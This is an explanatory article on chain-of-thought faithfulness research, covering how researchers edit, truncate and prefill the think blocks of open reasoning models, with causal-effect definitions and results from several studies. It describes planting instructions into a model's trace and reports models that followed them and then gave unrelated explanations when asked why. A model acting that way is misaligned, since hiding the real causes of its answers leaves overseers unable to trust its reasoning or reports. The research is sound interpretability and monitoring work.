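# Editing, truncating and prefilling the think blocks of open reasoning models as causal tests of their reasoning

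## Think blocks, chat templates and the edits they allow

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it replies. The working is written between two markers, in a span called the think block. The text inside the block is the trace, and everything the model writes after the block closes belongs to the answer stage. When the model's weights are open, so that anyone can download and run them, a researcher can stop the model partway through its trace, delete a sentence or insert a false one, and let the model continue from the altered text. The researcher then checks whether the final answer has changed.

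People run these experiments because they want to use traces as evidence of how a model reached its answer. Someone who reads a trace to find out why a model recommended a treatment assumes that the trace influenced the recommendation. Reading alone can't establish this, because the model could write the same plausible derivation even if it got its answer straight from the question. Editing the trace is a more direct test, though what a changed or unchanged answer proves depends a good deal on how the researcher made the edit.

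A shopping sum makes a convenient test case. Pens cost £2 for three; how much are 18? Suppose a model writes this trace:

1. 18 pens make 6 groups.
2. Each group costs £2.
3. 6 × 2 = 12.
4. Check: 12 / 2 = 6 groups, correct.

It then answers 12. The trace is made up, and any rollout counts attached to it are inventions too. (A rollout is one sampled continuation from a given prefix to a final answer.)

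### Text that depends only on earlier text

Language models read and write tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, write the probability of a continuation $c_1,\dots,c_n$ after a prompt $p_1,\dots,p_m$ as a product with one factor per token:

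$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n \mid p_1,\dots,p_m)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(c_i \mid p_1,\dots,p_m,c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})$$

The right-hand side does not depend on who wrote the earlier tokens. The weights stay fixed during the run. The software caches intermediate results for speed, but these are computed from the tokens, so they change with the text once the researcher recomputes them. After "each group costs £2", the model has the same distribution over next tokens whether it wrote that sentence or a researcher typed it in.

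The earlier tokens fix a probability distribution over answers, and each run draws one answer from it. Qwen's *Quickstart*, the documentation for Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, recommends sampling with some randomness in thinking mode (a temperature of 0.6). It warns against greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most probable token, because greedy runs can perform worse and repeat themselves endlessly. So two runs from the same prefix may end differently with no edit at all. If, hypothetically, 96 of 100 unedited rollouts on the pens question end in 12, a single edited rollout that ends in 10 is weak evidence that the edit changed the answer, because 4 unedited ones also missed 12. A test should therefore compare edited rollouts with a fair number of unedited ones.

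### How a conversation becomes one string

A chat template, a piece of code that ships with the model, turns a conversation into the single string that the model receives. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) describes the template for Qwen3. Each turn starts with an opening marker and the name of the role, followed by the text and an end marker. For the pens question, the string contains a complete user turn with the question, then another opening marker and the word "assistant". The model continues from there. It opens its think block with `<think>`, writes the four steps, closes the block with `</think>`, and gives its reply. DeepSeek-R1 uses the same pair of tags.

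OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss, use separate channels instead of think tags. In their format, called harmony, every message has a header with a role and, for the model's own messages, a channel. The model writes its trace in a message on the "analysis" channel and its reply in a separate message on the "final" channel. In OpenAI's example, the user asks "What is 2 + 2?" The model restates the question and calls it simple arithmetic in the analysis message, then gives the sum in the final message.

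An edit that closes the think block has to use the model's own format. Qwen3 closes the block with a single token, `</think>` (151668). In gpt-oss, ending the reasoning and starting the answer takes a sequence: `<|end|>` (200007), `<|start|>` (200006), the word "assistant", `<|channel|>` (200005), the word "final" and `<|message|>` (200008). If `</think>` is inserted into a gpt-oss trace, the block stays open and the tag becomes part of the reasoning text.

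### The edits

A prefill is text that an auditor places at the start of the model's turn for the model to continue. Every edit below is a kind of prefill. The auditor renders the conversation up to the word "assistant", appends the edited text, and lets the model continue from there.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, write the simplest case as a concatenation:

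$$X_i = P + \text{open} + C_i + \text{close} + S$$

Here $P$ is the rendered prompt, $C_i$ is the first $i$ sentences of the trace, and $S$ is a cue that draws out an answer at once, for mathematics the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and the start of an answer box. $X_0$ has no trace and $X_n$ has all of it. The answer that comes back from a cut trace is a forced early answer. In the same notation, the pens trace allows these edits:

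| Edit | String the model receives | What the model still writes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut and close | P + open + steps 1–2 + close + cue | The answer |
| Cut and continue | P + open + steps 1–2 | The rest of a trace, the closing marker, a reply |
| Alter a step and continue | P + open + "18 pens make 5 groups" | The rest of a trace, the closing marker, a reply |
| Alter the conclusion and close | P + open + steps 1–2 + "6 × 2 = 14" + close | A reply |
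| Plant text at the start | P + open + "I remember this one, it comes to 9" | Nearly the whole trace, the closing marker, a reply |

Cutting a think block short and closing it is also an ordinary product feature. Qwen describes a two-pass "thinking budget", in which the first pass generates up to the budget. If the closing token has not appeared by then, the code appends a sentence saying that the user's time is short and the solution has to come now, closes the block, and generates again. Because that sentence is inside the think block, the model answers from a trace that appears to have been cut short for lack of time. Scalena and colleagues put their cue after the closing marker, which leaves the trace as the model wrote it but gives the model almost no room to reason in the answer stage.

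In one experiment, *VERS* (2026) prompted the small model Qwen3-1.7B for a trial answer at every paragraph break and stopped when four in a row agreed. It then compared several ways of continuing from exactly the same text on 387 questions. Using the agreed trial answer lowered accuracy by 13.7 percentage points compared with letting the model keep thinking, while closing the think block and letting it write a normal reply lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. Both methods are called early stopping, but their accuracy differs by nearly ten points, presumably because the model continues to reason after the block closes.

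If a step is altered to give a false count of 5 groups, the model may carry the error through and answer 10, or correct the count and answer 12. Altering the conclusion can make the trace contradict itself. Step 4 of the pens trace checks the figure 12, so an auditor who writes 14 in step 3 has to delete or rewrite the check. A rewritten check with correct arithmetic gives 7 groups, which contradicts step 1. Longer traces contain many such cross-references.

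Closed APIs mostly do not allow any of this. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the proprietary frontier models because their APIs do not support prefilled reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes access to the raw trace, which the company's hosted models do not provide.

### Faults that imitate a result

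Some chat templates delete earlier reasoning. Qwen3's template strips every think block before the latest user turn that is not a tool result. OpenAI similarly recommends dropping gpt-oss's earlier analysis messages once the model has sent a final message, with an exception for tool calls in progress. This saves tokens in a chat product but can mislead an auditor. If she stores an edited trace in a finished assistant turn and asks for the answer in a new user turn, the template removes the trace, so the edited and unedited conditions become the same string and the answers match. This looks like strong evidence that the trace had no influence, but the model never saw the edit. Printing the rendered string before the run catches this.

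Chat templates can also add think tags themselves. When thinking is switched off, Qwen3's template inserts an empty think block, so any text the auditor appends after it becomes part of the answer. The templates for QwQ, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, and Qwen3-Thinking-2507 already include the opening tag, so an auditor who adds one ends up with two. For Qwen3, deleting the whole trace and closing the block produces almost the same string as the official switch to non-thinking mode. The "no trace" baseline may therefore measure the effect of changing modes as well as the effect of losing the text.

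DeepSeek-R1 sometimes produced an empty think block unprompted, so DeepSeek advised users to start every output with the opening tag and a line break. According to NVIDIA's *deepseek r1 0528*, this is no longer necessary for the later R1-0528 version. Rollouts with an empty block have no trace to edit, so leaving them in the sample reduces the measured effect of editing.

Length limits can distort results even more. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) first ran an open model with a budget of 1,024 tokens, and thinking appeared to reduce its rate of committing to a wrong answer to between 45 and 95%, depending on the condition. But 35 of the thinking rollouts committed to no answer, and in 31 of those the budget had run out before the think block ended, leaving no answer to score. With 4,096 tokens, no rollout ran out, the wrong-commitment rates rose to 85–100%, and the apparent benefit of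 thinking disappeared.

A cut can also fall in the middle of a token. Tokenizers encode common strings as single tokens, so splitting one forces a boundary that the model rarely saw in training. Xu and colleagues give the example of a prompt that ends in "natural language processin". Llama 3.2 1B assigns the obvious next letter, "g", a probability of only 0.002. In training, "processing" was always one token, so the fragments "process" and "in" are evidence that the word is not "processing". In their tests, where a model had to repeat a sentence from a prompt that ended partway through a token, accuracy fell by 60 to 95%.

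*SuperBPE* (2025) exempts chat models from the problem because special tokens separate the user's text from the reply. A cut inside the model's own turn lacks this protection. In English, cutting after a complete word and before the space is usually safe. With Qwen3's tokenizer, however, 68% of punctuation boundaries in Python and 20% of word boundaries in Chinese fall inside a token. One repair, token healing, removes the last token or so and makes the model regenerate text that matches what was removed. Xu and colleagues found that it gave mixed results, while a recent exact method, which samples among all the token sequences that could cover the prompt, restored accuracy to 100%. For a plain truncation, it is simpler to cut the list of token IDs the model produced, without converting it to text.

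### Where the tests came from

Most of these edits descend from work in 2023 by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. It predates think blocks. The main model, with 175 billion parameters, was a chat assistant that reasoned because the prompt told it to think step by step, and it wrote four sentences on average. The researchers then asked for the single most likely answer in a fresh user turn. (Through Qwen3's template, with the reasoning in a think block, that second question would have erased the reasoning.) They drew 100 samples of reasoning for each problem, on eight multiple-choice tasks, and ran four tests:

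- **Early answering.** Cut the reasoning after each sentence in turn, from none to all, and ask for the answer.
- **Adding mistakes.** Have another model write a mistaken version of one sentence, put it in place of the original, let the assistant continue from there, and ask for the answer. By the researchers' own reading, at least 80% of the mistakes were plausible ones.
- **Paraphrasing.** Have a model that cannot see the question reword the opening sentences, then continue. If the useful information lay hidden in the choice of words, accuracy should fall.
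- **Filler tokens.** Replace the reasoning with a row of dots, up to the length of the longest sample. If the model only needed more computation before answering, the dots should help.

Lanham and colleagues summarized the first two tests with one number per task, the area over the curve. The curve plots how often the model gives the same answer as it does with its complete reasoning, against the share of the reasoning it received. If the answer never changes, the curve stays at 100% and the area above it is zero. In an invented example, the pens trace has match rates of 20% with no steps, 30% after step 1, 60% after step 2 and 100% from step 3 on. The shortfalls are 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0 and 0, and the trapezoid rule gives an area of about 0.38. They computed an area for each length of reasoning and averaged them, weighting each length by its share of the samples.

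| Task | Area, early answering | Area, adding mistakes | Accuracy without and with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28, 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42, 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68, 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71, 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59, 63 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82, 84 |
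| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88, 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96, 96 |

The main finding is how much the tasks differ. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% on the bottom three tasks. The accuracy gained from reasoning is a poor predictor of how much the answer depended on it. LogiQA gained about one point of accuracy but has the second-largest area. At the low end, answers on ARC Easy had little room to change, since the model was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning. The areas for added mistakes are larger on every task. I would not attribute all of that increase to the mistakes, because the model resampled the rest of the reasoning, and a new sample sometimes leads to a different answer even without an added mistake.

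Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. The dots didn't improve accuracy either, and slightly reduced it on some tasks. Newer models, however, can benefit from filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 17 kinds, such as counting sequences and lists of animals, on 13 recent models with visible reasoning switched off. Many of the models improved, by up to 13 percentage points, but the benefit varied with the task and the filler. Every kind of filler helped Qwen3-235B count variables in code, but none helped it with multi-step arithmetic. Extra computation on the question doesn't always explain the improvement, because on one multiplication test it persisted when the researchers blocked the filler from using any earlier text.

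To study the effect of model size, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that takes less compute, the share of answers that stay the same with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion one. On addition problems, where the researchers could set the difficulty, answers changed less often with larger models and with easier sums. They concluded that more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. Faithful reasoning truly represents how the model reached its answer, but the tests measure only whether the answer depends on the text. The researchers wrote that they had no separate way to see the model's internal process, and offered each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure.

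Current think blocks can also be much longer than four sentences of prompted reasoning. Qwen's sample code for its thinking models allows 32,768 tokens of output. The 2023 figures are best treated as historical, and later researchers have repeated the edits on models with real think blocks. Scalena and colleagues forced gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B to answer early. Napa and colleagues tested whether gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking detect edits.

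There is little evidence on the newest open models, and no think-block edits on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 seem to have been published. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports a related experiment on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using 1,205 questions with supporting passages. Removing the trace changed 23.9% of the answers, while removing all the passages changed 6.9%. But the experiment used the API and supplied the trace in a separate call that asked for the answer. The model therefore read the trace as a supplied document, which may not have the same effect as a trace inside its own open turn.

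## What it means for a reasoning trace to drive an answer

A researcher who edits a trace and leaves the question unchanged is testing how the trace affects the answer, much as in a drug trial. Causal inference has exact terms for what such experiments measure, which are useful here because two experiments that both edit the trace can measure quite different things.

### The causal graph

```
question ───► trace ───► answer stage ───► final answer
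    │                         ▲
    └────── direct path ──────┘
```

The upper arrows follow the order of the text. The direct path exists because the question is still in the context when the model replies. On the pens question, the model may copy 12 from step 3 or recalculate it from the prices in the question.

The graph shows the answer stage separately because the model can keep reasoning there. It may correct an altered step or ignore the trace and start over. (Measurements of how often this happens come later, with the edits that imply a particular new answer.) A cue that prompts for an immediate answer prevents most of this further reasoning, so the same edit can have a larger effect with the cue.

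*Correlation or Causation* (2025) uses interventions on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 to sort their behaviour into four patterns. In a causal chain, the question affects the answer only through the trace. In a common-cause pattern, the model's hidden belief determines the answer, and the model writes the trace to fit it. In isolation, the answer depends on the question alone, as with a memorized fact. In a fully connected pattern, every causal link has some influence. Any model that generates text token by token is fully connected to some degree, so the practical question is which links have effects large enough to detect.

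"Trace" in this graph means the text. The model also computes internal states at every position of the trace, and those states depend on the question as well as on the words. If a researcher keeps the words and swaps the question, the software recomputes the states, and whatever they carry from the new question counts as direct influence. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) stops the answer tokens from attending to the question tokens, but treats question information held in the states at trace positions as part of the trace's path, and therefore as indirect influence. The text-based definition suits these experiments better because an edit changes only text.

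### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2001, gives the standard definitions of total and direct effects. In its example, a drug causes headaches, and patients treat them with aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug's total effect is the difference in outcome between treating and not treating patients when their aspirin use is free to change in response. Its direct effect is the difference when aspirin use stays the same whether or not they get the drug.

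Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and whom the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is its effect when aspirin use is held at whatever the patient takes without treatment. This effect is zero, because untreated he takes none. The controlled direct effect instead holds aspirin use at a level the researcher picks, and it is not zero if that level is above zero. Likewise, the question's direct effect on the answer may depend on which trace is held fixed.

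To measure the natural indirect effect, we would leave the patient untreated but give him the aspirin he would have taken under treatment. Pearl notes that such effects are hard to estimate in people because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. With an open model, however, a researcher can run the model on both questions, keep both traces, and combine either question with either trace.

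Suppose she does this with the pens question and a variant about 27 pens, where the correct answer is 18. The invented figures below show how many rollouts out of 100 end with the answer 12.

| | Trace for 18 pens | Trace for 27 pens | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about 18 pens | 96 | 30 | 90 |
| Question about 27 pens | 85 | 1 | 1 |

Write $A(q,t)$ for the share of rollouts that end in 12 when the model reads question $q$ and trace $t$, and mark the 27-pen versions with a star. Measured from the original question and trace, the effects are:

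$$\text{total}=A(q,t)-A(q^*,t^*)=96-1=95$$
$$\text{direct}=A(q,t)-A(q^*,t)=96-85=11$$
$$\text{indirect}=A(q,t)-A(q,t^*)=96-30=66$$

The direct and indirect effects sum to 77 percentage points, 18 short of the total. In a linear system they would sum to the total exactly. Here the question and the trace are partly redundant, so changing one at a time understates their combined effect. The effects also depend on the starting point. If we start from the 27-pen question and its trace, swapping in the other question adds 29 points and swapping in the other trace adds 84.

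In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) applied this scheme to twelve language models that predate think blocks. GPT-4 wrote an altered version of each question, and the researchers filtered the results by hand. For example, one question is whether Poseidon is similar to Vulcan, and the altered version replaces Vulcan with Neptune. They measured the indirect effect by giving a model the Vulcan question with the Neptune reasoning, and the direct effect by giving it the Neptune question with the Vulcan reasoning. Each effect is the drop in accuracy compared with when the question and reasoning match.

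Paul and colleagues use "controlled" differently from Pearl. Their natural effects use reasoning written by the tested model, and their controlled effects use reasoning written by GPT-4. There is no controlled indirect effect in Pearl's sense, because holding variables fixed never disables the direct path. Their "controlled indirect effect" is an indirect effect measured with GPT-4's reasoning. The table gives the indirect effect, then the direct effect, in percentage points.

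| Task | GPT-4, own reasoning | ChatGPT, own reasoning | ChatGPT, GPT-4's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions that combine facts) | 40.0, 22.2 | 15.3, 9.1 | 2.6, 13.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 21.0, 30.0 | 56.3, 1.0 | 57.8, 16.6 |
| Causal understanding | 29.1, 48.0 | 21.1, 27.4 | 4.6, 10.8 |

Giving ChatGPT another model's reasoning instead of its own made little difference to the indirect effect on mathematics, but on StrategyQA it reduced the effect from 15.3 to 2.6. Measurements made with another model's reasoning are therefore a poor substitute for those made with the model's own.

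GPT-4's low indirect effect on mathematics shows that it could recover from reasoning about the wrong problem. When Paul and colleagues supplied reasoning for the altered problem, GPT-4 tended to treat it as incorrect and continue with correct steps, so it reached the correct answer through further written reasoning after the swap. The result does not establish whether GPT-4 had used its own reasoning on the original problem, and the researchers list among their limitations that the measure does not evaluate the model's real internal process.

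### Sufficiency, necessity and overdetermination

A trace is necessary for an answer if the model would not have given that answer without it. In the invented pens example, removing the trace lowers the share of answers that are 12 from 96% to 90%, so the trace is hardly necessary. If the share without a trace had been 5%, the trace would have been close to indispensable.

A trace is sufficient if it leads the model to the answer even when the question no longer does. We can test this by keeping the trace and changing the question. With the question about 27 pens, the model still answers 12 in 85 of 100 rollouts when given the old trace, compared with 1 of 100 without it, so the trace is largely sufficient by this test.

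The question is also largely sufficient, since on its own it produces the answer 12 in 90 rollouts. An answer with two sufficient causes is overdetermined, and removing either cause leaves it in place. This makes an unchanged answer hard to interpret. If deleting the trace still gives 12, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have copied 12 from step 3 even though it could have worked out the sum without that step.

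Replacing the trace is a different test from removing it. When the think block contains the trace for 27 pens, the share of 12s drops to 30, because the model now has text that points to 18. Someone who ran only this test would conclude that the trace matters a great deal, even though deleting the trace suggests that it hardly matters.

Real measurements show a similar split. Wang and colleagues used editing to test four questions per model and task, and they report results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on 500 questions from each of four benchmarks.

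The four tests check whether the answer changes when the trace is cut short, replaced with a row of dots, or replaced with a counterfactual trace written by DeepSeek-V3.2, and when the question is replaced with a counterfactual one but the model's own trace is kept. The early cuts are scored by the area over the curve, as in the 2023 tests. The last three columns show the share of answers that changed in the other three tests.

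| Task | Accuracy (%) | Area, early answering | Dots (%) | Other trace (%) | Other question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 86 | 0.10 | 56 | 80 | 43 |
| ARC Challenge | 73 | 0.18 | 52 | 86 | 41 |
| StrategyQA | 61 | 0.38 | 73 | 73 | 22 |
| LogiQA | 26 | 0.57 | 70 | 98 | 41 |

On ARC Easy, the model usually reached its answer from a small part of its trace, yet a counterfactual trace changed four in five answers. This roughly matches the pattern in the pens table. The 56% for dots fits less well, because a model that barely needs its trace should give mostly the same answers without it. But a row of dots is strange text in that position and may itself change the model's answers. The LogiQA row is weak evidence because 26% is about what guessing would score on four-option questions, and guesses change easily under any edit.

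### Three claims about a trace

People who say that a trace "drives" an answer may be making any of three claims:

- **Influence:** text in the think block can change the answer.
- **Production:** this trace produced this answer.
- **Description:** the trace describes the computation that led to the answer.

Authors often move from one of these meanings to another without saying so. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that build chain-of-thought reasoning (the older name for a written trace) into a model or dataset also present it as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI, 16 of 42 papers did.

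Showing that a trace can influence an answer doesn't show that the original trace produced the original answer. In the pens table, a trace for another problem can make the model give an answer other than 12, but the model answers 12 in 90 of 100 rollouts without any trace, so the original trace may have had no effect in the original run.

Whether a trace produced an answer is a question about a single run, so an average over 500 questions can't settle it either. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) analyse one trace at a time. They divide it into units, build a causal model of how the units depend on one another, and estimate how much each unit adds to the log probability of the output that follows. The number of forward passes (single runs of the network) grows in proportion to the number of units. On four reasoning models, the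 scores matched the models' behaviour under perturbation better than those of rival methods.

A trace can also produce an answer without accurately describing how the model computed it. Suppose the model computes 12 directly from the question, writes steps 1 and 2 because worked solutions usually have such steps, puts 12 in step 3, and then copies it into the reply. The trace produced the answer, since changing the 12 in step 3 would have changed the reply, but the derivation in steps 1 and 2 played no part.

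Models also produce inaccurate traces without any planted text. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports unfaithful reasoning on realistic prompts in 5.3% of question pairs for DeepSeek R1 and 16.3% for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Some researchers define faithfulness by the graph itself. Wang and colleagues call a trace faithful when the question affects the answer only through the trace, which for question $z$, trace $x$ and answer $y$ means

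$$p(y\mid z,x)=p(y\mid x)$$

The blogger nostalgebraist had already rejected this standard in *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*, arguing that a strict chain from question to trace to answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for the trace to reflect how the model reached its answer.

A trace can be an accurate account of the model's reasoning without driving the answer. If a question is easy, the model may settle it before writing anything, and the trace and the answer then both reflect that earlier reasoning. Nor is a trace accurate just because it drives the answer, since the answer may depend on it in a way that a reader can't see. For example, the stated argument in a trace could be that the answer is A because of B, while the choice of words encodes a different argument, that the answer is A because of C. A reader would then come away with the wrong reason, even though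 the answer depended only on the trace.

*Correlation or Causation* takes the opposite view of the common-cause pattern, treating the trace as an after-the-fact explanation. The pens question shows why we can't tell from the graph which view is right. One model might divide 18 by 3 and double the result internally, then write those steps down. Another might recall 12 from a near-identical training example and write the same steps. Both models still answer 12 after we delete the trace, but only the first model's trace describes how it got the answer.

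nostalgebraist also offers a thought experiment about edited traces. An experimenter asks someone which language is most commonly spoken in Paris, then takes over the person's voice with a machine. The voice says that everyone in France speaks Italian, and the machine switches off just before the last word of the conclusion. "Italian" would be consistent and false. "French" would be true, but a consistency test would count it as unfaithful. So when a model rejects a planted error on an easy question, the result mostly tells us how it handles a conflict between the text and what it knows. Larger models find more questions easy, which may explain much of the fall in measured faithfulness with size that Lanham and colleagues reported.

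The argument also implies that the written reasoning matters on hard problems, because a calculation too long for one forward pass has to carry its intermediate results forward in written tokens. nostalgebraist supported this by observing that rows of dots don't help models by default. Baherwani and colleagues' filler results weaken that support, though not for Qwen3-235B on multi-step arithmetic, where one would expect written intermediate results to matter most.

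A trace can also be accurate but incomplete. A common test puts a hint in the prompt and marks the trace as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the trace doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short text must omit most of a large computation. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed this test were faithful by other measures. How well a trace describes the computation is therefore a matter of degree, and a trace that omits one cause of the answer may still report others correctly.

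### Planted reasoning

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted a line of reasoning in the think blocks of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B. They wrote 50 requests for lists of five, chosen so that one item almost always appeared in the answer, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century.

The planted line was a first-person instruction to leave that item out. One version gave an absurd reason: "I must avoid Einstein because HE IS A HUMAN." The other gave a plausible reason, that pseudo-scientific groups and political propaganda had co-opted his name. The model then continued the trace and wrote its list. The researchers drew 100 samples for each combination of request, model and condition, 45,000 in all, and counted how often the expected item appeared.

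| Model | No planted line (%) | Absurd reason (%) | Plausible reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 |

The paper's figures are not fully consistent. The main results give 95% as the lowest baseline for any DeepSeek-R1 request, but an appendix lists 3 of 50 requests below 90%. The direction of the change is clear, because the rate fell on all 46 requests in the paired comparison, and it also fell in a smaller test with lists of three and eight items.

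This is strong evidence of influence. Hao and colleagues also conclude that traces are more than narration after the fact, but the experiment does not establish this for the traces the models wrote themselves, because the planted line was never part of the model's own reasoning. In the baseline runs, the model could have picked Einstein straight from the question every time, without its trace making any difference, and still have dropped him once the line appeared. In the pens table, the experiment fills in the cell where the trace points to another answer but leaves the "no trace" column empty.

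In the edited runs, the planted line caused the omission, but this shows only the effect of a sentence the researchers wrote. To test the model's own sentences, later experiments remove or resample them, or take a trace the model wrote under a hint and pair it with a prompt without the hint.

When the item was missing, the researchers asked the model why. The models failed to acknowledge the planted line in 82 to 99% of replies when it gave the absurd reason, and in 29 to 86% when it gave the plausible one. Many replies gave an unrelated explanation, such as that the list favoured a diversity of fields. Qwen3-235B repeated the plausible reason in 71% of replies, which would be hard to do by guessing, so the planted line was probably still in the input, even though Qwen3's standard template would have removed it by then. In the published DeepSeek-R1 transcripts, a system prompt tells the model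 that its think section is private, which may well have discouraged it from disclosing the line.

Another objection to the main result is that the models may have been following an instruction that happened to be in the think block, since "I must avoid Einstein" reads like an order. The published transcripts strengthen this suspicion because the planted text in them also says that the final list should not include him. The comparison between the two reasons strengthens it too. If DeepSeek-R1 had been weighing reasons, the plausible one should have worked better, but the absurd one removed the item more often. The absurd version was also the more forceful order, with "must" instead of "should" and "NO Einstein" at the end.

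In a small comparison, Hao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-0528 for the five most important American presidents and placed the same hostile line about Lincoln in the user prompt, the system prompt, or the think block. The model left Lincoln off the list in all three cases but explained the omission differently. When the line was in the user prompt, the model attributed the exclusion to the user in its trace and said so when asked. When the line was in the system prompt, the model referred in its trace to something in "the assistant's think section", and when it was in the think block, the model described the exclusion there as "my own decision". In both of these cases, it gave the user an unrelated historical reason.

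The researchers take this as a sign that the model adopts planted text as its own. They may be right about how the model talks about the line, although the line itself contained the words "my own decision". But the line had the same effect on the list wherever it was placed, which if anything supports the objection. The evidence also comes from a single request and is described through example transcripts without counts. Testing whether the line worked as a reason or as an order would take two more conditions: a planted order with no reason, and a planted consideration that counts against Einstein without telling the model to leave him out.

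## Forcing an early answer from part of the trace

Forcing an early answer tests how the words the model wrote itself affect its answer, rather than words planted by a researcher. Cutting the trace after each sentence and forcing an answer each time shows how the answer develops. Lanham and colleagues did this with four-sentence traces, and current think blocks can be cut in many more places.

### The procedure

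1. Let the model answer the question normally and save its trace.
2. Split the trace into sentences.
3. For every number of sentences from none to all, build a string from the prompt, the opening marker, that many sentences, the closing marker and an answer cue.
4. Let the model complete each string, and extract the answer.
5. Compare each answer with the one from the full trace, and plot the agreement against the position of the cut.

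The forced answers are compared with the model's own answer, right or wrong, because the aim is to find out when that answer settled. In the invented match rates given earlier for the pens trace, the answer settles at step 3, where the model writes 12. Step 4, the check, makes no difference to the forced answers.

Small choices in steps 4 and 5 affect the curve. A model may write 3/2 at one cut and 1.5 at another, so Scalena and colleagues used a symbolic algebra library to compare mathematical answers. When they could extract no answer, they counted the cut as a disagreement, so a badly formatted reply is counted the same way as an unsettled answer. Reading the model's confidence from the first token of its answer can also mislead. If the final answer is 49 and the first token is 4, a model that is about to write 420 appears confident in 49. Scalena and colleagues discarded traces with such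 a collision, which made up about 9% of the total but 57% for Gemma on one competition dataset.

Missing answers distort results more when a trace is cut by accident. The token limit in *Committed Before Reasoning*, described earlier, made thinking look helpful until Heejin Jo, the paper's author, read the raw text behind the missing labels. Forcing an answer mostly avoids this problem because the researcher closes the think block and prompts the model for a reply, but missing answers should still be counted separately.

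Forced answers also flicker. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence in three Qwen3 models. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, they found about three brief flips per trace, where the answer changed for up to three sentences and then changed back. They define the last switch as

$$t^*=\max\{\,i : A_i\neq A_{i+1}\,\}$$

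where $A_i$ is the forced answer after $i$ sentences, and set $t^*=-1$ if the answer never changes. A single stray answer near the end of the trace would move $t^*$ almost to the end. They therefore also smooth the sequence, accepting a new answer only once it has held for several sentences in a row.

### Where the answer settles

Scalena and colleagues ran the procedure on gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. They used two sets of competition mathematics problems (MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025), the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest single rise in confidence:

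$$i^*=\arg\max_{1\le i\le n}\,(p_i-p_{i-1})$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's confidence after $i$ sentences. If we treat the invented match rates for the pens trace as confidences, the rises are 10, 30, 40 and 0 points, which puts the boundary at step 3.

Unlike the last switch, this boundary doesn't move when a stray answer turns up late in the trace, but its definition doesn't guarantee that the answer stops changing there. In their main text, Scalena and colleagues define $p_i$ as the probability of whichever answer is most likely at that point, so the largest rise could be towards an answer that the model later drops. They report that this rarely matters, because confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between its no-trace and full-trace levels in all their traces.

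The model's confidence usually rises abruptly. Across 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in a trace was a median of 4.6 times the second largest. On MATH-500, confidence was mostly close to either its no-trace or its full-trace level. Adding a single sentence of the trace typically took the model from no clear answer to its final one.

The position of that sentence depends more on the model family than on the task. Gemma often reached the boundary after 13–23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Gemma therefore often wrote more than three quarters of its trace after a forced answer would already have matched the final one.

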